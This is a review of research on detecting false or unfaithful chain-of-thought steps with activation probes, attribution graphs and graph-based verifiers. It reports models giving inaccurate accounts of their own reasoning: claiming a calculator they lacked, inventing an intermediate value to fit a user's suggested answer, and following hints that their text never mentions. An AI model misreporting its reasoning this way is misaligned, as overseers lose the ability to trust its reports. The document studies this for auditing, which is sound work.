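An auditor needs to know which step is false and whether the model recovered from it. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that estimates both separately as the model writes.

The first estimate is an ordinary probe's score for the current step. The detector averages the activations within the step, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first, because later tokens carry more of the step's meaning. The second is a running estimate of whether the reasoning so far has come to rest on something false:

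$$c_t^{\text{step}} = P(\text{step } t \text{ is hallucinated} \mid z_t), \qquad c_t^{\text{run}} = g(z_t,\ c_t^{\text{step}}),$$

where *z<sub>t</sub>* is the averaged activation and *g* is a second small network. During training, the running estimate incurs a penalty if it stays low when the step score is high:

$$L_{\text{sync}} = \sum_t \max(0,\ c_t^{\text{step}} - c_t^{\text{run}})^2\,(c_t^{\text{step}})^2$$

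With a step score of 0.9 and a running estimate of 0.4, the penalty is 0.25 × 0.81, or about 0.20. With scores of 0.2 and 0.1, it is only 0.0004, so low step scores have little effect. The penalty is zero when the running estimate is higher than the step score. It therefore pushes the running estimate up after a suspicious step but still lets it fall if the model corrects itself.

Three open models answered questions that required combining facts or reasoning through several stages, producing about 8,200 usable solutions with 202,000 steps. Claude 4.5 labeled every step twice, once for whether it introduced something false or unsupported and once for the state of the reasoning so far. Claude's input included information about whether the final answer was correct, and human experts reviewed a sample of its labels. The table shows AUROC, with the strongest baseline for each task.

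| Model | Single steps | Best baseline | Whole solution, judged at the last step | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.878 | 0.828 | 0.727 | 0.611 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.811 | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.913 |

Lu and colleagues also report that the detector correctly classified 78% of whole solutions as they unfolded. For Llama, this is only a little better than flagging every solution as hallucinated, since about 73% of its final answers were.

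All of the baselines use the model's internal state, so the study doesn't show that activations reveal more than the text does. The probe learned to reproduce labels that a model had assigned by reading the text. Its clearest advantage over a step verifier is therefore that it is faster and uses less compute, since it adds almost nothing to the computation the model already does.

The detector misses more false steps early in a solution, when an auditor would most like to catch them. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the step probes for Llama caught only about a third of false steps in the first third of a solution, but over 80% in the last third. The probes were nevertheless better at ranking early steps, with an AUROC of about 0.89 compared with 0.82 later, so a lower threshold for early steps might catch some of the missed errors. The running estimate also lags. In one example, the step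 score dropped soon after the model corrected itself, but the running estimate came down only after several more correct steps.

### Reading the text with a second model

Probes need activations, which the developers of many leading models don't share. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, avoid this problem by giving the finished text to a small open model and examining that model's activations. Their detector takes a source document, a question and an answer. It combines 18 kinds of measurement, the most important of which is how much each attention head attends to the source while the small model processes the answer. The idea is that the small model's attention should differ between sentences the source supports and sentences it doesn't.

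The detector was trained on 72,135 examples from five collections. On RAGTruth, which contains document-based answers by six models including GPT-4, the best setups had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84. An earlier method, which examines the model that wrote the answer, had about 0.73. The size of the reading model made little difference, as seven models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters differed by only 0.023.

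Singh and colleagues' detector performed worse on a collection they had kept out of training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was 67% to 70%, while an existing model that only checks text against a source scored 75%. They attribute the drop to having cut the source documents in their training data to 1,200 characters, far shorter than the documents in the held-out collection. The detector also uses some measurements that don't come from activations, such as word overlap and the score of another hallucination detector.

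A second model's activations can help show whether a claim matches its source, but they contain no record of how the first model produced the claim. Using them is closer to verifying a step than to inspecting the reasoning path, and it can't distinguish two runs of the first model with identical text.

### When the answer becomes readable

Activations can also show whether a model seems to have settled on an answer before its text states it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested this with nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, which takes the model's final step of converting activations to token probabilities and applies it to earlier layers. They counted the model as committed at a step if the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the answer had already appeared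 in the text.

Suppose the model writes five steps, passes the threshold in the second, and states the answer in the fifth. The activations and the text agree on only the first step, when neither contains the answer, and the fifth, when both do, so the agreement is 40%. Across all models and problems, Li and colleagues found an average agreement of 61.9%, with a range from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task to 91.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B on questions that draw heavily on knowledge.

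The other 38.1% can include more than steps written after the model had reached its answer. Disagreement also counts cases where the text mentions the correct answer as a possibility before the activations favor it, and a model heading for a wrong answer may never pass the threshold. Agreement also tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if low agreement meant that models didn't need their steps. However, the planning task accounted for much of that pattern.

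Li and colleagues give better evidence about one kind of disagreement, in which the text continues but the probability of the answer barely changes. This kind accounted for 58.0% of the mismatches their detectors recorded. Replacing the text of steps that showed only this pattern hardly changed accuracy, while replacing neighboring or random steps reduced it more. Cutting the reasoning off at such a step also gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random one. They call these steps "confabulated", which is misleading for an audit because the label describes timing, and such a step can be true and is closer to one that is correct but unused.

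### Motivated reasoning before and after the text

Researchers can also use probes to look for an influence that the model's text leaves out. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, hinting at each option in turn. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it chose that option either way, and resistant if it kept a different answer. They then removed responses that mentioned the hint and trained nonlinear probes on the rest. These probes did better than linear ones.

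After the model had written its reasoning, probes separated motivated responses from aligned ones better than GPT-5 nano, a small model that was given the question, the hint, the reasoning and the answer. The advantage was clear for the Qwen and Gemma models and smaller for Llama. Before the model had written anything, probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the full text. A harder test was to predict which responses would be motivated, distinguishing them from all others, including resistant ones. The AUROC on this test was between 0.65 and 0.82.

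Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked how accurately a probe on Qwen's activations could identify which option an expert had supposedly recommended. At one middle layer, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance midway through, and 95% near the end, just before the model answered. The text never mentioned this hint.

The comparison with GPT-5 nano doesn't show how a strong monitor would do. The probes may also have used a simpler signal. When a model can answer correctly without a hint, a hint that matches its answer will usually be correct, and a hint that changes its answer will usually be wrong. A probe could therefore separate many motivated and aligned cases by detecting whether the model represents the hinted option as plausible. That would still be useful, but it falls short of detecting rationalization itself. If an auditor already knows about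 the hint, removing it and running the model again is a more direct way to check whether it changed the answer.

### Pushing a model toward a wrong answer

The probes described so far only read the activations. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a probe to change them and then examined the steps the model wrote. They tested five small Qwen and Gemma models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

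They first took the activation at the last token before the reasoning began. For each layer, they averaged these activations over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The alignment between a new activation and this direction predicted the model's final answer. On three of the tasks, the AUROC was at least 0.81, and above 0.9 for most models. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped accuracy most, it was only 0.69 to 0.88. This fits the finding by Kudo and colleagues that models work out multi-step arithmetic while writing the steps, not before.

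Cox and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it toward the wrong answer. At every token it wrote, they added a multiple of this direction to the activation:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". The model changed its answer in more than half of the cases. The control was an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to *w*. This also changed some answers, up to about half at high strengths in the smaller models, as one would expect if the push reduced them to guessing. The probe's direction always had a larger effect, and the gap was widest in the larger models.

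GPT-5 mini then checked whether the reasoning behind each wrong answer contained a false premise, and whether the conclusion followed. In some runs the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its true premises, and in others it invented a premise that made the wrong answer look right. For example, one test question asks whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. It is, because Mbappé is a soccer player and the phrase describes a kind of tackle. A model pushed toward "implausible" might state both facts correctly and still conclude that the sentence is implausible, or it might claim that Mbappé plays basketball, which would make the conclusion follow. Runs with both faults became more common as the push got stronger.

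This is direct evidence of how hallucinated steps can arise, because the researchers controlled the cause. When an ordinary trace contains a false premise followed by a wrong answer, the premise could have caused the answer, or the model could have generated the premise to fit an answer it was already likely to give. Here the model answered correctly until the researchers pushed it toward a particular wrong answer, and then the false premises appeared. If this also happens without a push, correcting a false step won't always correct the answer, because some false steps don't cause the answers they support.

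The experiment doesn't show how often that happens. Cox and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote, which may have made false premises more likely at each word. They also suspect that the direction represents a general idea such as "implausible" and not the answer itself. In that case, the push could have produced a false premise, which then led to the answer. This explanation fits the runs with true premises less well, since nothing in their text supports the conclusion. The study of premises also doesn't report how often a random push leads a model to invent one. In a test on one reasoning model, probes predicted the answer with some success, but pushing rarely changed it.

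### Whether probes detect falsity

A probe that predicts errors may be detecting something that often accompanies them, most obviously the difficulty of the problem. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing correct and wrong attempts at the same problem. For the Qwen model on which the probe had an AUROC of 0.953, wrong attempts still had higher error scores on average (0.48 compared with 0.28). But the difference was only 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The comparison covered just 18 problems, but it suggests that much of the original AUROC came from recognizing problems the model was likely to get wrong.

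In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, Yuan and colleagues had the model solve each problem 12 times and used the probe to choose the attempt least likely to be wrong. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. With a larger Qwen model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. They count the experiment among several failed attempts to use the signal to fix errors, and conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. But choosing between finished attempts only requires telling right from wrong on the same problem, which is what an auditor wants from a probe.

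A probe can also get its answer from the format of a question. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the effects of the questions' source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. But each type of reasoning came from its own source, so removing the effects of the source necessarily removed the differences between the types too. The experiment therefore shows that a perfect score on data like this can't establish what the probe detected, but it doesn't prove that the probe detected only format.

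A probe's accuracy can also depend on how the test sentences are worded. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) cites a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that adding negations to the test sentences reduced a well-known truth probe, SAPLMA, to random accuracy. SAPLMA was also the strongest baseline for single steps in the streaming study. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that if a model answers truthfully throughout the training data, a probe cannot learn to distinguish "true" from "what the model will say", because the two always match. It recommends including examples in which the model gives deceptive answers, where these are available.

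Even a probe without these flaws would have trouble detecting an error that the model represents as true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, and the same association gives a correct answer to where he studied. If the model has learned nothing useful about a person, it has to produce a city without such an association.

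To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as an error of association. They then trained probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. For a Llama model, the probes' AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69 for errors of association, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for the other errors. The probability the model gave its own answer was no better than chance at detecting errors of association, with an AUROC of 0.49.

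They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Some similarity between correct answers and errors of association was unavoidable, because their sorting method selects errors that depend on the name in the way correct answers do. But other measurements, such as the size of the activations at the name, were also similar for the two groups. The prompts asked for single facts, not steps in a longer argument, but "Obama was born in Chicago" could easily appear as a step, and a probe would probably rate it much like a correct one. Errors of association made up 14% of responses about the most popular group of subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

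This limitation may become more serious as models improve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that as models more often say when they are unsure, most of the remaining errors are confident ones, which are the hardest to detect from signals of uncertainty.

### Finding the step where a solution fails

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran one of the stricter tests of whether probes can find a particular step in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They had two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solve hard mathematics problems. They then had the model continue each wrong solution several times from regularly spaced points and recorded how often it reached the right answer. In some solutions, the model could still succeed up to a certain step but almost never afterward, and they trained probes to find that step.

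For comparison, they used a rule that looks only at a solution's length and always guesses the same fraction of the way through, because these steps usually come about 70% to 75% of the way through. A probe trained specifically to find the step in the smaller model's solutions failed to beat this rule in all ten runs. An average of several probes beat it under one of two training setups. The only probe they tested for this on the larger model did worse than the rule every time.

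The probe was better at predicting whether the final answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.81. But a classifier that used eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger gap, 0.79 for activations against 0.59 for text, but they used only the first step and a simple word-frequency classifier. The apparent advantage of a probe depends a good deal on how strong a text classifier it is compared with.

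The failure to find the step is not conclusive. The labels are noisy because they come from only 4 to 16 continuations per point. For about half of the solutions, the activation recorded for the last step came from an earlier one. The target was also the point where the model could no longer recover, which may differ from the first false statement.

### Results on other models and subjects

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, trained a detector on labels for false steps. It checks the sequence of activations across a whole solution for the unusual jump that they expect a first error to cause. On ProcessBench, its AUROC for single steps was 0.75, compared with 0.678 for a plain linear probe. But it correctly identified the first error in 34.4% of cases, compared with 46.3% for a method based on the model's token probabilities.

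They also trained the detector on one model's activations and tested it on another's:

| Trained on | Tested on Qwen | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.936 | 0.391 | 0.354 |
| Llama | 0.515 | 0.935 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.488 | 0.585 | 0.939 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank correct steps as more suspicious than false ones. The collapse isn't very surprising, because each model learns its own arrangement of activations, so a direction that is meaningful in one model may not be in another. With enough labeled steps, an auditor can train a new probe for each model.

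Failure on a new subject is a bigger problem, since an auditor rarely knows in advance what kinds of reasoning will come up. Alvarez and Baheri trained the detector on three of their four collections and tested it on the fourth. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.75 to nearly 1 when they trained and tested on the same collection. A second version kept more of its accuracy on most new collections and nearly all of it on new models, but it needs the correct labels for the steps it is judging. They use it to argue that a common signal exists, and acknowledge that it can't serve as a detector.

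Some probes carry over to new material. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes designed to detect invented names and other entities as a model writes. Simple linear probes had an AUROC above 0.85 on long answers, and the results suggest that the probes also detected other kinds of errors. Invented entities are a favorable case for probes, because a model that makes up a name is unlikely to be recalling a strong association. Even so, at a 10% false alarm rate, the best probes detected only about two-thirds of them.

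## Tracing the computation behind a single step

A probe can estimate how likely a step is to be false, but it can't show how the model arrived at that step. An attribution graph is meant to show this by mapping which features influenced which others on the way to one output. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or multiplication. With a good enough graph, an auditor could compare a written step with the computation that produced it.

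### How to make an attribution graph

Mapping a model's own units doesn't work well, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore built a more readable substitute for part of the model. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the small network that follows attention in each layer, while keeping nearly all of its own features inactive at any moment. The features in layer *ℓ* have the values

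$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}),$$

where *x<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the model's activation at that layer, *W*<sub>enc</sub> is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features from that layer and all earlier ones then add up to an estimate of the small network's output:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

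Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true output while penalizing active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

The substitute is inexact, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the small networks in a smaller model with transcoder features, the most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time, on a test that excluded easy predictions. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the real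 model on that prompt.

With attention fixed, the direct influence of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is how active the source is and *w* is the strength of the connection. The software works backward from the output token through these links. To include indirect routes, it ignores the signs of the links, scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, and adds up the routes of every length:

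$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \cdots$$

Here *Ã* contains the scaled links, and its square covers routes with two links. In an invented example, a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The output gets 0.5 of its input from Texas features, 0.3 from the word "capital", 0.1 directly from "Dallas" and 0.1 from an error node. The Texas features get 0.8 of their input from "Dallas" and 0.2 from another error node. The total influence of "Dallas" is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The unexplained share, which comes from the error nodes, is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. In a real example from the smaller model, the unexplained share was 39%.

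Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the software removes the nodes and links that matter least to the output. The default setting cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and loses about 20% of the explanation. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so researchers group similar features by hand to make it readable.

The graph is a hypothesis about the real model, because a substitute model can produce the same output by a different method. Researchers test it by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The predictions were much less accurate for layers far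 beyond the change. In their case studies, they usually tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the graphs look somewhat better than they are.

### Intermediate results that never reach the text

The Dallas prompt comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), but the numbers above are made up. The paper uses the prompt to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorized the completion. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland led it to answer "Sacramento".

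This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate result, although the word never appears in the text. The graph also had direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a memorized association as well as the two-step route.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also differ from what the graph shows. Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. In the graph, one group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another used a memorized fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is a valid way to add, and a step verifier would approve it, but it doesn't match the computation in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain addition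 by imitating explanations in their training text, but learn to do addition by a separate process.

Haiku used the same addition feature when it completed an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It calculated the year by combining the volume number with features for when the journal was founded. Swapping in a feature for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998. A reader would probably assume that the model had remembered the date. An auditor might reasonably trust a remembered date and a calculated one to different degrees, but couldn't tell from the citation which one it was.

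### Real, invented and backward calculations

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three written calculations. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it got its answer from the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

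In the third case, the user asked for the same cosine but added that they had worked through the problem by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and the upcoming 5 led to 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, and the model wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its steps to reach the new one. With the square root, the model got the correct result regardless of the suggestion.

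The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees, so the model hallucinated the 0.8. A calculator is enough to find the error, but the graph also shows where the false number came from, which the written steps can't. It is some of the clearest evidence available that a model can invent an intermediate result to fit an answer it already has.

The evidence has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that in the second case the model may have done some calculation that their method missed. The graph of the third doesn't show why the model used the user's answer at all, because that depends on attention, which the method treats as fixed. They also chose examples where they already knew roughly what they would find. An auditor who suspected that the user's answer had influenced the model could have changed that answer and run the model again, without making a graph.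 The examples don't test whether graphs help when nobody knows what to suspect, which is when they would be most valuable.

### Features for known and unknown names

Some features in Haiku affect whether it attempts an answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays, Haiku responded that it couldn't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations with a user. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a sport apparently at random.

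They then looked at a hallucination they hadn't induced. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So the features appear to respond to a familiar name even when the model doesn't know the answer to a particular question about it. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that probes have trouble with errors based on strong associations.

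Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and boosting the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The method is likely to fail in several predictable situations, some common in reasoning.

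The most serious omission from the graph is attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(B)". It doesn't show how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer, because that step depended on attention. The researchers had to investigate further to find features that respond to the correct option. This is a problem for auditing, because many experiments on unfaithful reasoning use multiple-choice questions.

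Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all of the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. A transcoder trained on ordinary text tends to be least accurate on unusual input, which is where an auditor would most want an explanation.

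A standard graph includes only active features, so it can also miss effects that depend on a feature being inactive. For example, a model may hallucinate because something has switched off its "can't answer" features. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they suspect it matters, but without a suspicion they would have to search through millions of features to find it.

A trained person needs about one to two hours to understand a graph, not counting intervention tests, and each graph explains a single token. The average solution in the study by Bogdan and colleagues has 144 sentences, so even with one graph per sentence, it would take at least 144 hours. Lindsey and colleagues themselves caution against relying on the method for safety audits. They say that finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe, since there would be a significant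 chance that the method had missed a problem.

### Results from other models

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Previous research had found units that, for any starting year, promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's graph found sensible features that respond to larger numbers, including one that also responded to a date in Roman numerals.

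But the most influential of these features for the prediction "18" didn't adjust to the starting year. It mainly promoted years above 60, so it could favor 62 even after a starting year of 90. Goodfire made the graph from one sentence, in which "a large number" and "a number larger than 11" are nearly equivalent. A reasonable label based on a single graph can therefore be wrong about what a feature does on other prompts.

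Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode later wrote a joint report on this work, with an opening essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Several groups had reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on small models, where the mechanisms tended to be less interesting. Error nodes still often prevented them from tracing the important connections.

The joint report also raises a doubt about the addition example. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of the same task show a collection of memorized sums. A transcoder can reproduce the right output for each prompt while breaking up the structure the model uses across prompts, and more than one set of features may describe the same computation. Haiku's explanation about carrying the 1 fits neither account,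 so it was probably still inaccurate, but it is less certain how the model did the addition.

Researchers have started to trace attention, which earlier graphs left out. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where anyone can generate graphs for several open models, now offers a version of the graphs that includes it.

### Using graphs to detect false steps

Reading graphs by hand is too slow for checking long reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, automates the task with a method called circuit-based reasoning verification, or CRV. It relies on the idea that false steps leave a recognizable pattern in the graph, even if nobody interprets the individual features. The researchers tested it on Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

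1. They replaced the small network in every layer with a transcoder. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, and only the 128 most active could contribute at any token.
2. For every written step, they made an attribution graph at the step's last token.
3. They pruned the graph and reduced it to a list of statistics. These included the number of active features in each layer, how active they were, how densely they were connected, the length of the shortest route from the prompt to the output, and the probability of the most likely next token.
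4. They trained a classifier, made up of many small decision trees, to predict from these statistics whether the step was false.

The study used three sets of problems. Two were computer-generated, one with Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false") and the other with arithmetic on single-digit numbers. The third was GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. If a solution contained an error, the study discarded everything after the first false step, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation based on a wrong number should count as correct.

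The last column of the table gives the false alarm rate when CRV catches 95% of false steps.

| Problems | Steps | False steps | CRV's AUROC | Best other method's AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 79.6% |

CRV had the highest AUROC on all three datasets. On arithmetic, it kept its advantage among problems with the same number of operations, so that advantage wasn't just due to longer problems producing more errors.

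These scores look much less useful when they are used to flag errors. In 10,000 Boolean steps, about 20 are false and 9,980 are correct. To catch 19 of the 20 errors, CRV would wrongly flag 79.2% of the correct steps, or about 7,900. Only one flag in 417 would mark a real error, hardly better than the one in 500 found by checking steps at random. The same calculation for arithmetic gives 114 errors caught and about 3,660 false alarms, so about 3% of the flags would be right.

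A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but catch fewer than 95% of errors. On arithmetic, CRV's average precision across all thresholds (the AUPR) was 28.9%, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. On Boolean logic, it was still below 1%. The Boolean result is also imprecise, because a test set with a fifth of the steps would have contained only about 50 false ones.

### What CRV's results depend on

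The table compares CRV with methods that use the model's output probabilities or activations, but not with a step verifier that reads the text. For the two computer-generated sets, a short program can check each calculation, and the researchers used one to help label the steps. For GSM8K, the labels came from Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model that read each step along with the problem and the correct final answer. CRV's task there was to predict, from the graph, a judgment that another model had made from the text. The results therefore can't show that graphs reveal errors a good reader would miss.

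The labels are also uncertain. When the researchers checked about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, the larger model's judgments matched people's on 84.1% of them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, this agreement was only 0.26, compared with 0.42 between people. Most disagreements were about steps after an earlier error. The researchers then excluded those steps, so the labels they used are probably more reliable than the ones in this check. They say they also reviewed many of the GSM8K labels by hand, but they give no agreement figure for them.

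The probes in the comparison were weak, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56. Lu and colleagues trained a probe on a Llama model of the same version and size, and it had an AUROC of 0.878 for single steps. The questions and labels were different, so the AUROCs don't measure the same thing, but CRV might have had a smaller lead over a better probe.

Another result raises doubts about whether CRV detects faulty computation on GSM8K. The researchers also tried making the graph at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being judged. On arithmetic, the AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.860, as one would expect if the error occurred while the model was writing the step. On GSM8K it didn't fall (0.703, compared with 0.702). The model may have already begun the faulty computation by then, or the classifier may have learned to recognize situations in which errors are likely,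 such as difficult problems. The second explanation would be a weakness that CRV shares with many probes.

CRV also depends heavily on the kind of problem it was trained on:

| Trained on | AUROC on Boolean logic | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

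A classifier trained on arithmetic did little better than chance on arithmetic word problems. The paper interprets this as evidence that different tasks produce different patterns of error. A classifier trained on all three datasets did nearly as well as the specialized classifiers on two of them. An auditor could therefore train CRV on several kinds of task, but would need labeled errors from each and would have little reason to trust it on a new one.

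The classifier uses how many features are active and how they are connected, but not what any feature means, so it can't detect whether an addition feature is active when the problem calls for addition. It relies less on the layout of the graph than on how active and influential the nodes are. Removing the statistics about connections and routes lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics about node activity and influence lowered it to 0.883.

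### Repairing a step by changing one feature

A flag from CRV can at least show which graph to examine. The researchers used one this way for the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Llama correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105. Each calculation is correct, but Llama should have added the remaining 7 before multiplying. CRV flagged the multiplication, and in the graph for that step the researchers found a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication.

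The researchers returned the model to the point just before the error, set that feature to zero and let the model continue. The model wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, which is right. In a second example, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model had reached 41 and then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. When they boosted a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These examples show that the features influenced the errors, which a probe's score can't establish. But a feature in the last layer acts just before the model chooses its next word, so suppressing it may have worked much like forbidding the word "Multiply", leaving addition as the obvious alternative. It is still unclear why the model was about to multiply too early. The paper describes the repair as a proof of concept, and two successes don't show how often suppressing such a feature would repair an error or spoil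 a correct step.

They also say that CRV takes far too much compute to serve as a practical verifier. It would be most useful to an auditor if it could distinguish runs with identical text but different computations, which no one can do by reading the text. These experiments don't show whether it can, because the classifier was trained and tested only on whether steps were correct.

### When the computation is spread out

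Tracing works best when a few parts of the model account for most of the computation. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave two small models school mathematics problems and copied features from a run whose prompt included worked examples into a run without them. In the larger model, this raised the probability of the right answer, but the useful information was spread widely across features, not confined to those that differed most between the runs. In the smaller model, it had no reliable effect. The features came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of worked examples than about the use of written steps.

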